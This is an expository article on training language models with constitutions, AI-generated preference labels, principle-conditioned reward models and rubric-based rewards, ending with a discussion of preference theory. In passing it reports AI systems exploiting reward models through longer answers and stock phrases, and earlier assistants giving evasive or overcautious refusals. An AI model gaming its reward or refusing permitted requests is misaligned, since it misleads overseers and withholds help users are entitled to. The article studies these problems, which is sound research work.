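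### What the first experiments found

In 2022 Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness and converted them into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters. The assistant trained on AI labels for harmlessness was significantly more harmless than the one trained on human labels, with little loss of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive.

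The changed instructions probably explain part of this advantage. The crowdworkers in the test were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, while the human labels used to train the rival model came from a time when evasive answers could win. Because the test compared current principles with outdated labels, it shows that being able to change the principles is useful, but not that a model judges harm better than people do.

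Training for too long against the reward model also made the assistant too harsh, or led it to add stock phrases to most of its replies, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and model labels more directly. They had a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, label pairs of answers that people had already labelled. They then fitted one reward model to each set of labels and trained a small language model against each reward model. Human evaluators compared both trained models with a baseline, the small model before this training.

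| Task and measure | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often evaluators preferred the trained model to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: the same | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences between models trained on AI labels and on human labels were not statistically significant for summaries or helpful dialogue. In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of labels did not improve on human labels alone.

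Evaluators rated the harmlessness of each reply separately because many replies were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. The training labels for the same task still came from pairs with a winner and a loser.

These results are good evidence that a model can replace labellers on fairly simple tasks. They are weaker evidence for constitutions, because the judge's instructions were short. One version only asked which answer was better. Another resembled the detailed guidance that human labellers receive, but it helped only on some tasks. On a further dataset, from Reddit, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for answer length.

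Lee and colleagues also trained a model without using a reward model. During training, a judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, and they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gave 50% each to 7 and 8, for instance, the score was 7.5 before rescaling. Like any scores, these give a weak ordering, meaning that two answers can tie. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time.

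Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that academic studies find AI and human labels about equally useful, but that the leading developers still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Turning public statements into principles

Because principles are ordinary sentences, people outside the company can write them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were familiar with generative AI and asked them how a chatbot should behave. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.

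To choose among these statements, the researchers divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a given statement, and multiplied the two chances. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with scores 0.72, while one with 98% and 50% agreement scores only 0.49, however large the first group is. The researchers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude. The cut-off was 0.723, so the first example would have just missed it.

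Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing answers, trying to change the wording as little as possible. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The original statement describes a standard that several answers can meet, but the rewritten principle also ranks the answers that meet it. Two perfectly respectful replies therefore no longer count as equally good if one is slightly more deferential, even though the participants never voted on whether more respect is always better.

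Other principles in this public constitution would affect the four answers differently. One is to choose the response that is easiest to understand and gives clear and concise answers, which could favour c because it is the shortest. Another is to choose the response least likely to give information without high confidence that it is valid, which counts against c if the judge knows the fact. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts.

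Two models were trained in the same way, with the same human labels for helpfulness, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The experiment therefore cleanly tests whether changing the text changes the model. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

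Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They rated the model with Anthropic's constitution 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

None of these tests measured how closely a model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledged this, and *C3AI* noted the following year that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution.

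### Reward models that take the principle as an input

In constitutional AI, a developer who changes a principle doesn't need new human labels, but she must run the judge again and train a new reward model. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a reward model that takes the principle as input, along with the prompt and the answers. Given two correct answers, the model should rank the shorter one higher under the principle "prefer the shorter of two correct answers" and reverse the ranking under "prefer the fuller explanation", without any retraining.

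The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and reserved 50 for a test called RABench. Ten language models answered each prompt while trying to follow the principle. Four leading models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which at least three of the four agreed on every pair. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. RABench contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Because the algorithm leaves out answers when too few of the four models agree on their order, the test can't measure how often a principle fails to determine the order.

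RewardAnything has 8 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning, scores every answer and ranks them all at once. In training, it earned more reward the closer it came to the four judges' verdict, and reversing two answers was penalised more when the judges' scores for them were further apart. If the judges had scored three answers 5, 2 and 1, reversing the top two was penalised more than reversing the bottom two.

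Yu and colleagues also tested the reward models on RM-Bench, an existing benchmark whose hard comparisons pair a short correct answer with a longer, better formatted wrong one. They gave the models a principle that put accuracy above presentation and length.

| Model | RABench | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 77.4% | 69.5% |
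| Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything started from | 71.3% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward, which outputs only a score | 63.0% | 72.6% | 52.6% |

Skywork-Reward did little better than guessing on the hard comparisons. A developer who knows that her reward model overrates long answers may therefore be able to fix this with a one-sentence principle, if the model can follow it. The RABench results are harder to interpret because GPT-4.1 and RewardAnything both had an advantage over Skywork-Reward. GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges that produced the correct rankings, and RewardAnything learned from rankings produced in the same way.

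RewardAnything's accuracy on RABench fell to 67.4% when Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing. Some drop was inevitable, because the correct order of the outputs depends on the principle. Accuracy fell less, to 73.9%, when the model had to score outputs without first writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning seems to help it apply the principle.

The researchers also trained a chatbot with RewardAnything as the only source of reward, using 2,000 prompts, one detailed principle about handling unsafe requests, and no human-labelled answers. After training, the chatbot refused slightly fewer harmless requests and more often offered an alternative when it did refuse.

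### Reward models that write their own principles

A principle that suits one prompt may be useless for another. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had their reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, write its own principles after reading a prompt and the answers to it. The model then uses these principles to criticise the answers and give each a score from 1 to 10.

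The researchers first checked whether such principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model from Google, scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filtered results benefit from hindsight, because choosing the principles required knowing the correct verdicts. Still, they suggest that good principles help and that models don't reliably write them without training.

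Liu and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-27B to write better principles. When the model compared several answers, it received a reward of 1 if it scored the best answer strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. The training data always had a single best answer, so a tie for first place counted as a mistake. This training encourages the judge to give answers a and d different scores even when none of its principles distinguishes them.

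DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times, with different principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 rounds, an answer can get any total from 32 to 320, which allows much finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10. Some of these distinctions may be noise. If a gets 257 and d gets 255, a ranks above d, though a person would probably call it a tie. The researchers also trained a second model to discard the less reliable rounds.

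The figures compare DeepSeek-GRM with a Bradley–Terry reward model on four benchmarks and give each model's average score. The Bradley–Terry model was built on the same base model and trained on all the compatible data.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | DeepSeek-GRM, one round | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 rounds with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
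| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM did better on average, but the plain score did better on two of the four benchmarks, including the one with verifiable answers. The principles contributed to the result, since removing them lowered the average for a single round from 69.9 to 67.5.

Yu and colleagues object that a model which chooses its own principles can't account for people who want different things. It might choose brevity as a principle for a factual question, with no input from the reader who wanted the 120 words of b. DeepSeek-GRM also learned to write principles from labelled comparisons, so people stated their preferences as labels even though the model produces written principles.

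### How developers use their constitutions now

Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a detailed document in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and says that it plays a crucial role in training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand the reasons behind what their developers want, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically.

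According to Anthropic, Claude still uses the constitution to create several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement how Claude makes these rankings, including whether it compares answers in pairs or scores them one at a time, whether it consults the whole document or only a passage, and what happens to ties. Anthropic also notes that its approach has changed significantly since 2023, so the six steps of the 2022 method may no longer describe it.

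OpenAI published the first draft of its own document, the Model Spec, in May 2024. At the time, *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as guidelines for the human labellers who rate the model's answers. OpenAI now calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the kind of measurement that Huang and colleagues lacked.

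OpenAI has also used the Model Spec to rank answers, at least for research. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world to test the document against their preferences. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, participants ranked four answers to each prompt, and a "Model Spec Ranker" based on GPT-5 Thinking agreed with them 80% of the time on average. OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec in response to the disagreements. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a framework for training, but that description doesn't specify whether a similar ranker also supplies rewards when the company trains its models.

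## The case for separate criteria checked one by one

When a judge model reads a whole constitution and picks an answer, it is hard to tell which principle determined the choice. To find out, a developer can split the constitution into criteria, have the judge check each one separately, and combine the results by a rule she writes down. For the factual question, she could replace "correct first, then shorter" with two yes/no questions: is the answer correct, and is it under 100 words?

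Checking an answer's length or a fact in it is easier than judging which answer is better. A program can count the words, and a judge with a reference answer only has to see whether two facts match. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models are more accurate on narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a text contains an apology, than on rating a text against a long policy. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Across the four sizes of model it tested on the narrow tasks, average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest, so even simple checks need a capable judge.

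Separate checks also make mistakes easier to trace. Suppose the final score wrongly puts c above b. If the judge marked c as correct by mistake, the developer needs a better judge or a reference answer. If the checks are right, she has given length too much weight. With only a single verdict for c, she couldn't tell which of these had happened.

### From checks to a score

The usual composition rule is a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight w, and s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

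score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

The last three columns give the scores of the four answers under different weights, with the weight for "correct" first.

| Answer | Correct | Under 100 words | Weights 3 and 1 | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| b | yes | no | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d | yes | yes | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The developer compares the totals to get pairwise judgements. With weights of 3 and 1, a and d tie for first, followed by b and then c. With equal weights, b and c tie, and with weights of 1 and 2, the wrong answer c ranks above the correct answer b.

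Answers a and d come first under any positive weights, because they meet every criterion that b or c meets and one more. The weights affect only the order of b and c, since each meets a criterion that the other fails. Anyone who reads the weights can see how the developer settles that conflict and can object.

Yes/no criteria are coarse. A correct answer of 99 words ties with answer a, even though someone who asked for a short answer would prefer a. Developers often use the judge's probability of "yes" instead, which removes most ties. If the judge is 95% sure that answer a is correct, 99% sure that answer d is, and certain about the length of both, a scores 3.85 and d scores 3.97. As with soft labels, part of the gap between two scores then comes from the judge's confidence.

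A criterion may also have nothing to do with the prompt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of applying a rule about animal protection to a conversation about cybercrime, where neither "yes" nor "no" makes sense. To handle such cases, the paper scores each rule by the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". When the rule is irrelevant, both probabilities are low, so their difference is close to zero.

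### What a pairwise label leaves out

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a pairwise label collapses all the criteria into one comparison. A developer can work out all six pairwise judgements from the eight checks in the table, under any weights, but she can't recover the checks from those judgements. With weights of 3 and 1, the ranking would be the same if c were a wrong answer of 130 words, so she couldn't tell whether c was short even from a complete set of labels.

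If a developer decides that length deserves less weight, she can recalculate the scores from the old checks. With labels, she would have to ask people to compare the outputs again, as Anthropic found when its old harmlessness labels kept favouring evasive answers.

Two judges can also agree on which of two answers is better while disagreeing about individual criteria. Xie and colleagues assembled 1,042 questions, each with six criteria and four answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o make all 25,008 checks. When team members checked 100 of the answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the criteria, counted by weight, but on 96.0% of 50 pairs. A wrong check often doesn't change which answer ranks higher. If the judge wrongly marks b as under 100 words, b rises from 3 points to 4 and ties with a, but it still beats c. Most of the disagreements were about softer criteria such as completeness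 and clarity.

Because each check is narrow, a small model may be able to make it. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion. They used this judge to train a larger model on science questions, and the larger model's share of rubric points rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the share reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. The small judge had an advantage in this comparison, because GPT-4o also graded the final answers and only the small judge had learned from GPT-4o's labels.

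Classifiers built on larger models predicted GPT-4o's checks slightly better, but the models trained with them scored lower, at 0.588 with the 4-billion-parameter classifier and 0.506 with the 8-billion one. Xie and colleagues suggest that these classifiers gave too many answers nearly full marks. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns little when all the answers score alike, even if the classifier is right about most criteria.

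### Weights or a strict order

Someone who puts correctness first may not want to trade it for anything. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used a strict order of criteria instead of weights. They gave four language models questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages from a legal handbook, and had a judge model label the answers. When the passages contain the evidence, the first criterion on which two answers differ decides between them:

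1. Answer behaviour: does the model attempt an answer?
2. Faithfulness: do the passages support it?
3. Correctness: does it agree with the reference answer?
4. Completeness: does it include the essential conditions and exceptions?

An answer that the passages fully support therefore beats one that they don't, even if only the unsupported answer is correct. When the passages lack the evidence, only answer behaviour counts, and declining to answer beats any attempt, even a correct one.

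Franzone and colleagues had 100 questions with six sets of passages each, or 600 cases. Each case had answers from four models, which form six pairs, so there were 3,600 comparisons. Only 1,220 had a winner, and the researchers discarded the other 2,380 as ties. Ties were bound to be common because the passages lacked the evidence in half the cases, and there the rule distinguished only between declining and attempting an answer. Four of the six pairs have a winner if two models decline and two attempt an answer, but none does if all four decline. Discarding the ties also loses the judgement that two refusals are equally good.

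Chosen and rejected answers in the retained pairs differed systematically in length, so reward models learned to judge partly by length, which none of the criteria covers. The models judged the legal answers much better when the researchers added examples balanced for length.

Weights can reproduce a strict order of yes/no criteria if each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. Weights of 3 and 1 do this for the two criteria in the example. But if the developer adds three style criteria worth 1 point each, correctness loses its priority even though its weight hasn't changed. A short wrong answer that meets all three now gets 4 points, and a correct answer that fails every minor criterion gets 3.

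Weighting some criteria much more heavily than others may also make training harder. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a study of safety training, weighting three components of the reward 1:4:1 or 1:1:4 made training unstable and worsened final scores. With a strict order, however, one wrong check on the first criterion overrules correct checks on all the others.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, object to adding up separate scores because doing so assumes that the judge applies the same standard across prompts, criteria and occasions. Their judge compares the two answers directly on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If a and b are level on correctness and a is much better on length, weights of 3 and 1 give (3 × 0 + 1 × 2)/4 = 0.5 in favour of a. This judge can prefer a 40-word answer to a 90-word one, whereas both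 would pass the check "under 100 words". However, it also writes new criteria for each pair, so its judgements aren't based on a single score for each answer, and the procedure doesn't rule out a cycle in which a is preferred to b, b to c, and c to a.

### From Sparrow's rules to rubrics for every prompt

Developers first had people check the rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that searches the web for evidence. One was "Do not offer financial advice." They showed each participant a single rule, asked them to get Sparrow to break it, and then asked whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model to predict these verdicts for any of the rules, and others to predict which reply people preferred, using ordinary comparisons. They then trained Sparrow on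 both kinds of reward. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Asking about one rule at a time showed which rules Sparrow broke, though participants didn't always agree on whether it had broken one.

Two years later, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model do the checking. In one of their experiments, annotators ranking replies about self-harm had favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. The researchers replaced such rankings with yes/no propositions, such as "the reply refuses the request" or "the reply criticises the user". Rules then sorted replies into classes according to which propositions were true. When the chatbot should refuse a request, refusing without criticism is ideal, refusing judgementally is less good, and complying is unacceptable.

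Mu and colleagues generated replies of each class and fitted weights that ranked them in the right order, so nobody had to state the weights. In the running example, any positive weights would work if "correct" gets more than "under 100 words", because these all rank a and d first, then b, then c.

They added the result to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness:

total reward = reward model score + weighted sum of the checks

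The weights therefore have to be large enough to outweigh differences in the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores b 2 points higher than a because b is longer, weights of 3 and 1 bring b to 5 and a to only 4.

The method needed only 518 hand-labelled replies, which the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions. On a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, the trained model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. A model trained only on helpfulness scored 95.8. Much of the advantage over human labels therefore came from avoiding the excessive caution those labels had produced.

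Sparrow's rules and OpenAI's propositions applied to many conversations. In 2025 researchers began to generate separate criteria for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared three designs:

- a fixed list for all prompts, such as "response is concise", with equal weights
- a rubric for each prompt, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls
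- a rubric for each prompt that the judge reads before giving one overall rating from 1 to 10

The overall rating spares the developer from choosing weights, but the rule for combining the criteria is again hidden in the judge. With the named categories, meeting other criteria can make up for failing an essential one. An answer that meets two important criteria gets 1.4, more than an answer that meets only the essential one.

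A pitfall is a criterion that an answer ought to fail, and scoring methods differ in how they count it. HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for bad content and divides by the total positive points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives points for avoiding bad content and divides by the total of all points. If the developer adds a 2-point penalty for misleading the reader, which only answer c incurs, the first method takes 2 points from c, while the second gives 2 points to every other answer and adds 2 to the total that all scores are divided by.

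| Answer | Subtracting the penalty | Crediting its absence |
|---|---|---|
| a and d | 4/4 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| b | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| c | −1/4 = −0.25 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The order stays the same, and all the gaps shrink by a third. The choice is therefore harmless when comparing answers to one prompt, but it raises averages over many prompts, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

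In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 instructions. A model checked answers against the checklists, and a program also checked some items. They used the scores to rank the answers, which turned the separate criteria into pairwise judgements, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting preferences.

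The benefit depended on the task, and checklists seem to work best when the prompt lists what the user wants. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces results from two tests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, checklists raised the model's score from 77.3 to 78.6, while training on the plain scores of a Skywork reward model lowered it to 76.0. On AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation, checklists raised the win rate from 33.5% to 36.2%, but the Skywork scores raised it to 44.8%.

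### When rubrics mislead the judge

People can't write a rubric for every prompt, so a model usually writes them. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these rubrics help a model judge answers. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, pick the best answer to each prompt in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and it was right 57.04% of the time. When it wrote a rubric first, its accuracy fell to 50.63%.

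Xu and colleagues report much better results with Rubric-ARM, a pair of models trained together on ordinary preference labels. One model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses it to judge which of two answers is better. The researchers first reward the judge for agreeing with the labels, then reward the writer when its rubric leads the judge to choose the answer labelled as better. They repeat these two steps, holding one model fixed while they train the other. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 across their benchmarks, compared with 58.9 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics and 70.1 for Rubric-RM, an earlier system whose writer and judge were trained separately.

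In one test case, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM's rubric began with the hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly. Another judge model preferred an answer about armed conflict.

Yue and colleagues also gave the untrained Qwen3-8B rubrics from Rubric-ARM and from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on each part of RewardBench 2.

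| Domain | No rubric | Rubric-ARM's rubrics | DeepSeek's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.2% | 47.7% | 50.5% |
| Focus | 74.4% | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| Mathematics | 59.0% | 51.8% | 62.7% |
| Precise instructions | 30.0% | 39.4% | 41.1% |
| Safety | 69.6% | 41.1% | 53.4% |
| Overall | 57.0% | 51.6% | 57.0% |

Rubrics from both sources improved results on precise instructions and focus but greatly worsened them on safety. Xu and colleagues included only precise instructions and focus from this benchmark in their average, which explains part of the conflict. Their choice of baseline explains more of it, because they compared Rubric-ARM with an untrained model that used rubrics. Yue and colleagues found that Rubric-ARM's judge did better without its rubrics (62.01%) than with them (60.79%), so some of the reported gain must come from training the judge on labels. Rubrics can still help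 a judge without such training. In Xu and colleagues' tests, rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini raised the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 64.9 to 71.3.

When Yue and colleagues had a model classify the failures of Qwen3-8B's own rubrics, 34.2% came from missing criteria and 24.1% from criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. They attribute these failures to the rubric writer seeing only the prompt. For the factual question, such a writer might include a criterion for background information, which favours b, and omit one for the particular error that c makes.

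*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measures how much a rubric's quality affects a judge's accuracy. It uses 300 pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style and for which Qwen3-8B had written both good and bad rubrics. A trained judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the better answer from the worse, so the 74.7% depends partly on already knowing which answer was better. Still, the judge clearly follows the rubric it is given, even a bad one.

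Kawabata and Sugawara's own method, C2, deals with this by giving the writer both answers and letting the judge reject the rubric. For each labelled pair, they sampled 16 rubrics and measured how far each one moved the judge towards the right answer. They trained the writer to prefer the most helpful rubric to the most misleading one, and the judge to tell them apart. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it compares the answers again without the rubric.

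| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 74.7% | 55.0% |
| The same judge with untrained rubrics | 75.6% | 52.8% |
| C2 | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Trained judge with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model | 78.4% | 70.4% |

The baseline here is a judge trained on the same labels without rubrics, so this is better evidence for rubrics than Rubric-ARM's average. For Tulu 3, a weaker model, rubrics from a much larger model helped far more than C2 did. The figures can't be compared directly with those of Yue and colleagues, because the untrained Qwen3-8B scores 69.7% on RewardBench 2 in one paper and 57.0% in the other.

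In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also had their rubric writer compare the answers first. They trained it on 3,000 examples, and with its rubrics an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks. They also found that older rubrics, written without this comparison, contained a lot of padding. Deleting some of those criteria at random and retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

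In the successful cases, a competent writer produced the criteria, usually after seeing the answers. But a writer that sees each pair may stress brevity for one pair and correctness for another, which can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A fixed rubric with fixed weights rules this out because it gives every answer a score, which guarantees a weak ordering (a ranking that allows ties). Criteria written for each pair are also not a standard that anyone stated in advance.

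Yue and colleagues propose using the same guidance for a whole domain. A model wrote reusable instructions from 100 labelled cases per domain, including how to compare answers, what to prioritise and how to handle ties. With these instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 70.48% on RewardBench 2 and 93.33% on the benchmark's safety questions. The instructions resemble a short constitution more than a checklist, and unlike a plain list of criteria, they can make one criterion depend on another.

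### Different judges, same criteria

Even with a good rubric, the results of training depend on which model judges the answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same medical rubrics and five different judge models. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about half the gain from training with the best judge.

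The researchers also trained with two judges at once and ignored answers when the two ratings were far apart. The best threshold excluded about 5% of answers in medicine and 24% in science, even though the science threshold was more lenient. This suggests that judges disagree more about what makes a good scientific answer, but the two fields also used different pairs of judges, which could also explain some of the difference. Their best version reached 0.364 in medicine, but this gain depends on the threshold. In a smaller test, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while ignoring 2% or 9% lowered it.

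These judges read the whole rubric and gave one rating, so we can't tell from the results whether they disagreed about particular criteria or about how to weigh them. The legal study is more informative on this point because its judges labelled each criterion separately. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt their preference pairs from the labels of other judges, 91.7% kept the same winner, only 1.2% reversed, and the remaining 7% or so presumably became ties.

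If several judges share a fault, their disagreements won't reveal it. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a model with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge, its average answer grew from 1,610 to 4,260 characters. Rubrics may encourage longer answers, since most criteria require something to be present and a longer answer has more chances to include it. In one set of rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the criteria were of this kind. A criterion like "under 100 words" favours shorter answers. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues added a length penalty while training with GPT-4o mini as the judge, answers averaged 1,815 characters and scored no worse.

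## Whether a statement is simpler than a full preference relation

Much of the appeal of principles and rubrics is that one sentence seems to replace a great many comparisons. Such a sentence can be simpler than a full preference relation in three ways. A developer may have fewer items to collect, because a person supplies one sentence instead of thousands of labels. The sentence may be shorter than a record of every comparison. It may also be easier to apply, so that a person or a program can quickly work out which of two outputs it favours. "Shorter is better" is simpler in all three ways. "Do what's best for humanity" is easy to collect and nearly as short, but it is very hard to apply.

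A simple statement is of little use unless it leads to the verdicts its author would give if she compared the outputs herself. The full assumption is therefore that people's actual preferences can be stated in text that is short, easy to collect, easy to apply and faithful to their own comparisons.

### Counting comparisons and bits

Ten outputs form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, but a developer needn't ask about all of them if she assumes that the person's preferences are transitive and have no ties. Ten outputs have 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings, and each reply to a comparison can at best halve the number that remain possible. In the worst case she therefore needs at least log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 replies, which rounds up to 22, and a good sorting procedure never needs more than 22. Recording one of these rankings also takes about 22 bits, or about 27 if ties are allowed.

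"Shorter is better" also orders the ten outputs, with ties between outputs of the same length. It has 17 characters, or 136 bits at the usual eight bits per character.

| Outputs | Pairs | Bits for a strict ranking | Bits for "shorter is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 136 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 136 |
| 36 | 630 | 138 | 136 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,529 | 136 |

For ten outputs, the sentence takes less work to collect than the full preference relation, but it is the longer description. At 36 outputs it becomes the shorter one, and the difference grows as outputs are added. The sentence also covers outputs that no model has written yet, which matters more to a developer because a model in training keeps producing new ones.

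Very few rankings have such a short description, though. Only 4,095 strings have 11 bits or fewer, so whatever code the developer uses, at most about one in 900 rankings of ten outputs has a description half as long as the ranking itself. The share is even smaller for larger sets of outputs. A statement is therefore simpler than the full ranking only if the preferences already follow a few features, such as correctness and length.

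If preferences have a simple structure, describing them can take far fewer statements than comparing every pair of outcomes. Answers that differ in ten yes/no features come in 1,024 kinds, which form 523,776 pairs, while ten short sentences can name the better value of each feature. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) argue in *CP-nets* that asking people about every outcome is usually infeasible because the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features, but that a concise specification is possible if the preferences have enough structure.

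### Other things equal

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson once told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He meant a square one of about the same height, wood, finish and price, not every square table. Philosophers call this a preference *ceteris paribus*, or other things equal, and Hansson thought most of the preferences people express are of this type.

Read this way, "correct is better" and "shorter is better" give the same preference relation as that of the person who could not weigh correctness against brevity. Outputs a and d tie and rank above b. Neither statement applies to comparisons with c, because c differs from each of the other outputs in both correctness and length.

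Output c can therefore rank above a and d, level with them, between them and b, level with b, or below b. All five weak orderings fit both statements. One of them, "correct first, then shorter", puts c last, and another, "shorter first, then correct", puts c first. Boutilier and colleagues note that other-things-equal statements are weak in this respect because they don't specify trade-offs. The two statements leave gaps in the preference relation, and somebody has to add a priority, a set of weights or another statement to turn it into a weak ordering.

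The result also depends on how the developer describes the outputs. With the earlier yes/no check for answers under 100 words, a and c are equal on length, so only the comparison between b and c remains undecided.

Boutilier and colleagues devised a way of recording such statements that also allows conditions. In a CP-net, short for conditional preference network, a person names for each feature the other features that affect her preference about it, and then states which value she prefers in each case. For the factual question, she might state that

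- a correct answer is better than a wrong one
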